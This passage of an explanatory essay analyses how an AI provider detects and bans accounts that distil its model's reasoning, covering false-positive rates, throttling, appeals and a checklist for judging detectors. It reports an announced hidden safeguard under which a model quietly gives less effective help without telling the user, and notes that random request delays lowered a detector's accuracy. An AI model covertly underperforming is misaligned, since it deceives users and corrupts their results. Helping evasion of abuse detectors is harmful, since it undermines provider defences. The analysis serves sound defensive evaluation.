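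The false-alarm rate is probably above 0.37% and well below 10.6%. The 0.37% counts a ban as wrong only if the user appealed and won, but more than 96% of banned users did not appeal. Some of them were probably innocent and opened another account or gave up. The 10.6% covers only users who appealed, and innocent users have more reason to appeal. If it applied to every ban, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong, which is probably a large overestimate.

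Even with a correct count of wrong bans, calculating the false-alarm rate would require dividing by the number of innocent accounts, including those Anthropic didn't ban. If there were 100 million innocent accounts, 42,000 wrong bans would give a rate of 0.04%, and 1.2 million would give 1.2%. The appeals and bans reported for a half-year also don't match exactly, since some of the appeals decided in that period must concern bans from the one before.

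The totals also cover much more than API abuse, including breaches of the usage policy, the consumer and commercial terms, and the rules on supported regions. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic banned researchers who were using Claude to study toxins, largely for medical purposes, on the grounds that they had used it from an unsupported region. Such a ban can be correct under the rules without showing that any detector recognised abusive behaviour.

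### Bans within two hours

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, makes separate claims about ban speed and false positives. According to 许, the two-hour figure refers to account bans, while the false-positive rate below 0.1% refers to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) separates the figures in the same way. Khilar combines them, writing that classifiers ban tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often in under two hours, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

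The 0.1% therefore can't be read as the share of honest accounts that Anthropic bans. If it applies to single requests, a firm that sends 21,000 requests a day could have up to 21 blocked by mistake each day. Anthropic can hardly ban an account after one blocked request, because it would soon lose its busiest honest customers. According to Radar Digital, accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and then possible bans. The error rate for those bans could be higher or lower than 0.1%.

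The two-hour figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, since an account it missed has no ban time. Fast bans are still useful because they force the operator to open more accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used about 3,500 accounts a day. If every account had lasted only two hours, keeping 3,500 active around the clock would have taken 42,000 accounts a day.

Anthropic also reports that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. Radar Digital notes that this is the company's own estimate of how much reasoning distillers extracted, and that Anthropic has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get round the full set of defences. The estimate covers all the measures together, so it doesn't show how much the bans contributed. Distillers can still learn from what remains. According to 许, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning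 scored 80.4% on a coding test, and one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%.

### Harm to honest customers

An agent that loses access mid-task may leave the work half done, for example with some records moved to a new database and the rest still in the old one. Throttling is much safer, because the agent can usually continue slowly. If the provider must cut an agent off, the error message should at least give the reason and a contact, so that the developer doesn't waste hours looking for a fault in the software.

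Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its safeguards block, if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The firm with 21 wrongly blocked requests a day would be charged about a dollar at the prices used earlier, but an interrupted agent could easily cost it more. Some developers also had to update their software because Anthropic now prevents new accounts from editing the earlier part of some conversations.

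Benchmark requests resemble distillation, so researchers who run them risk triggering a false alert. If the provider blocks them, they at least know that something is wrong. But in June 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted an Anthropic announcement of safeguards that users would not see. Fable 5 would give less effective help, without refusing or switching to another model, to hinder the development of competing models. A researcher affected by this could publish a score that is too low and would have no reason to appeal.

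Anthropic estimated that these hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguards could therefore affect a large share of those organisations' requests. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, for example, the share would be about 30%.

Throttling a shared network address harms honest users even when the suspicion is correct. Suppose 200 honest accounts at a university share an address with one suspected thief, and throttling it costs them $50 each, or $10,000 in total. If M is $5,000, even certainty about the thief would not justify the throttle. The provider should act on the one account instead. The same reasoning applies to a reseller with many honest customers.

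Monitoring also affects people who have no account with the provider. Anthropic's investigators found names, email addresses and working passwords in the user requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed to Claude. Anthropic's public report also describes some of those users' work. A provider can limit this intrusion by starting with request times, network addresses and automated checks, and letting a person read requests only when the evidence justifies it.

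A fast appeals process reduces the cost of mistakes. Suppose a wrongly suspended customer loses $2,500 a day. If an appeal takes eight days, F is $20,000 and the threshold for suspension is 80%. If it takes one day, F is $2,500 and the threshold falls to 33%. A provider that resolves appeals quickly can therefore act on weaker evidence, but it needs many staff. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took ten minutes to review, Anthropic would need about 46 people working on appeals for eight hours every day.

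### A checklist for a system in use

A provider, or a customer choosing a security product, can judge a detector by asking for six things.

1. **Tests on later traffic.** The team should fix the detector and its thresholds, then test them on weeks that come after the training data. It should also write down what it expects. Khilar recorded 68 predictions in advance and reported that 52 held, which makes the failures as easy to find as the successes.

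2. **Planted cases.** Checking a random sample of unflagged accounts is a poor way to find missed abuse. If an analyst checks 300 and finds nothing, up to 1% of them could still be abusive, or 1,000 accounts in 100,000. A red team gives a direct measure of the detection rate, especially if its members may adapt. In one of Khilar's tests, adding random delays of up to two seconds reduced the AUC for finding a campaign's other keys from at least 0.91 to 0.69.

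3. **Difficult honest customers.** The test should include new coding agents, benchmark runs, resellers and firms that share one job queue among several keys, with a false-alarm rate for each group. If a detector flags 150 of 500 new agent users and nobody else among 100,000 customers, its overall false-alarm rate is only 0.15%.

4. **Precision at the real base rate.** In 2,000 trials with simulated people's keys, Khilar's main search never picked one by mistake. The true error rate could still be as high as 0.15%, which would mean 150 false alerts among 100,000 keys. If only 50 keys were compromised, most alerts would then be false.

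5. **Time to detection.** The useful figure is the share of all planted cases, including missed ones, that the system stops within ten minutes, an hour and a day, along with the money lost by then. Some methods are slow by nature. Khilar estimates that finding even a strongly linked group among a million keys, with no known members to start from, would take about 34 hours.

6. **A second look at bans.** Independent reviewers should re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If they found 40 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the provider could estimate that 4% of its bans were wrong, which appeal figures alone can't show.
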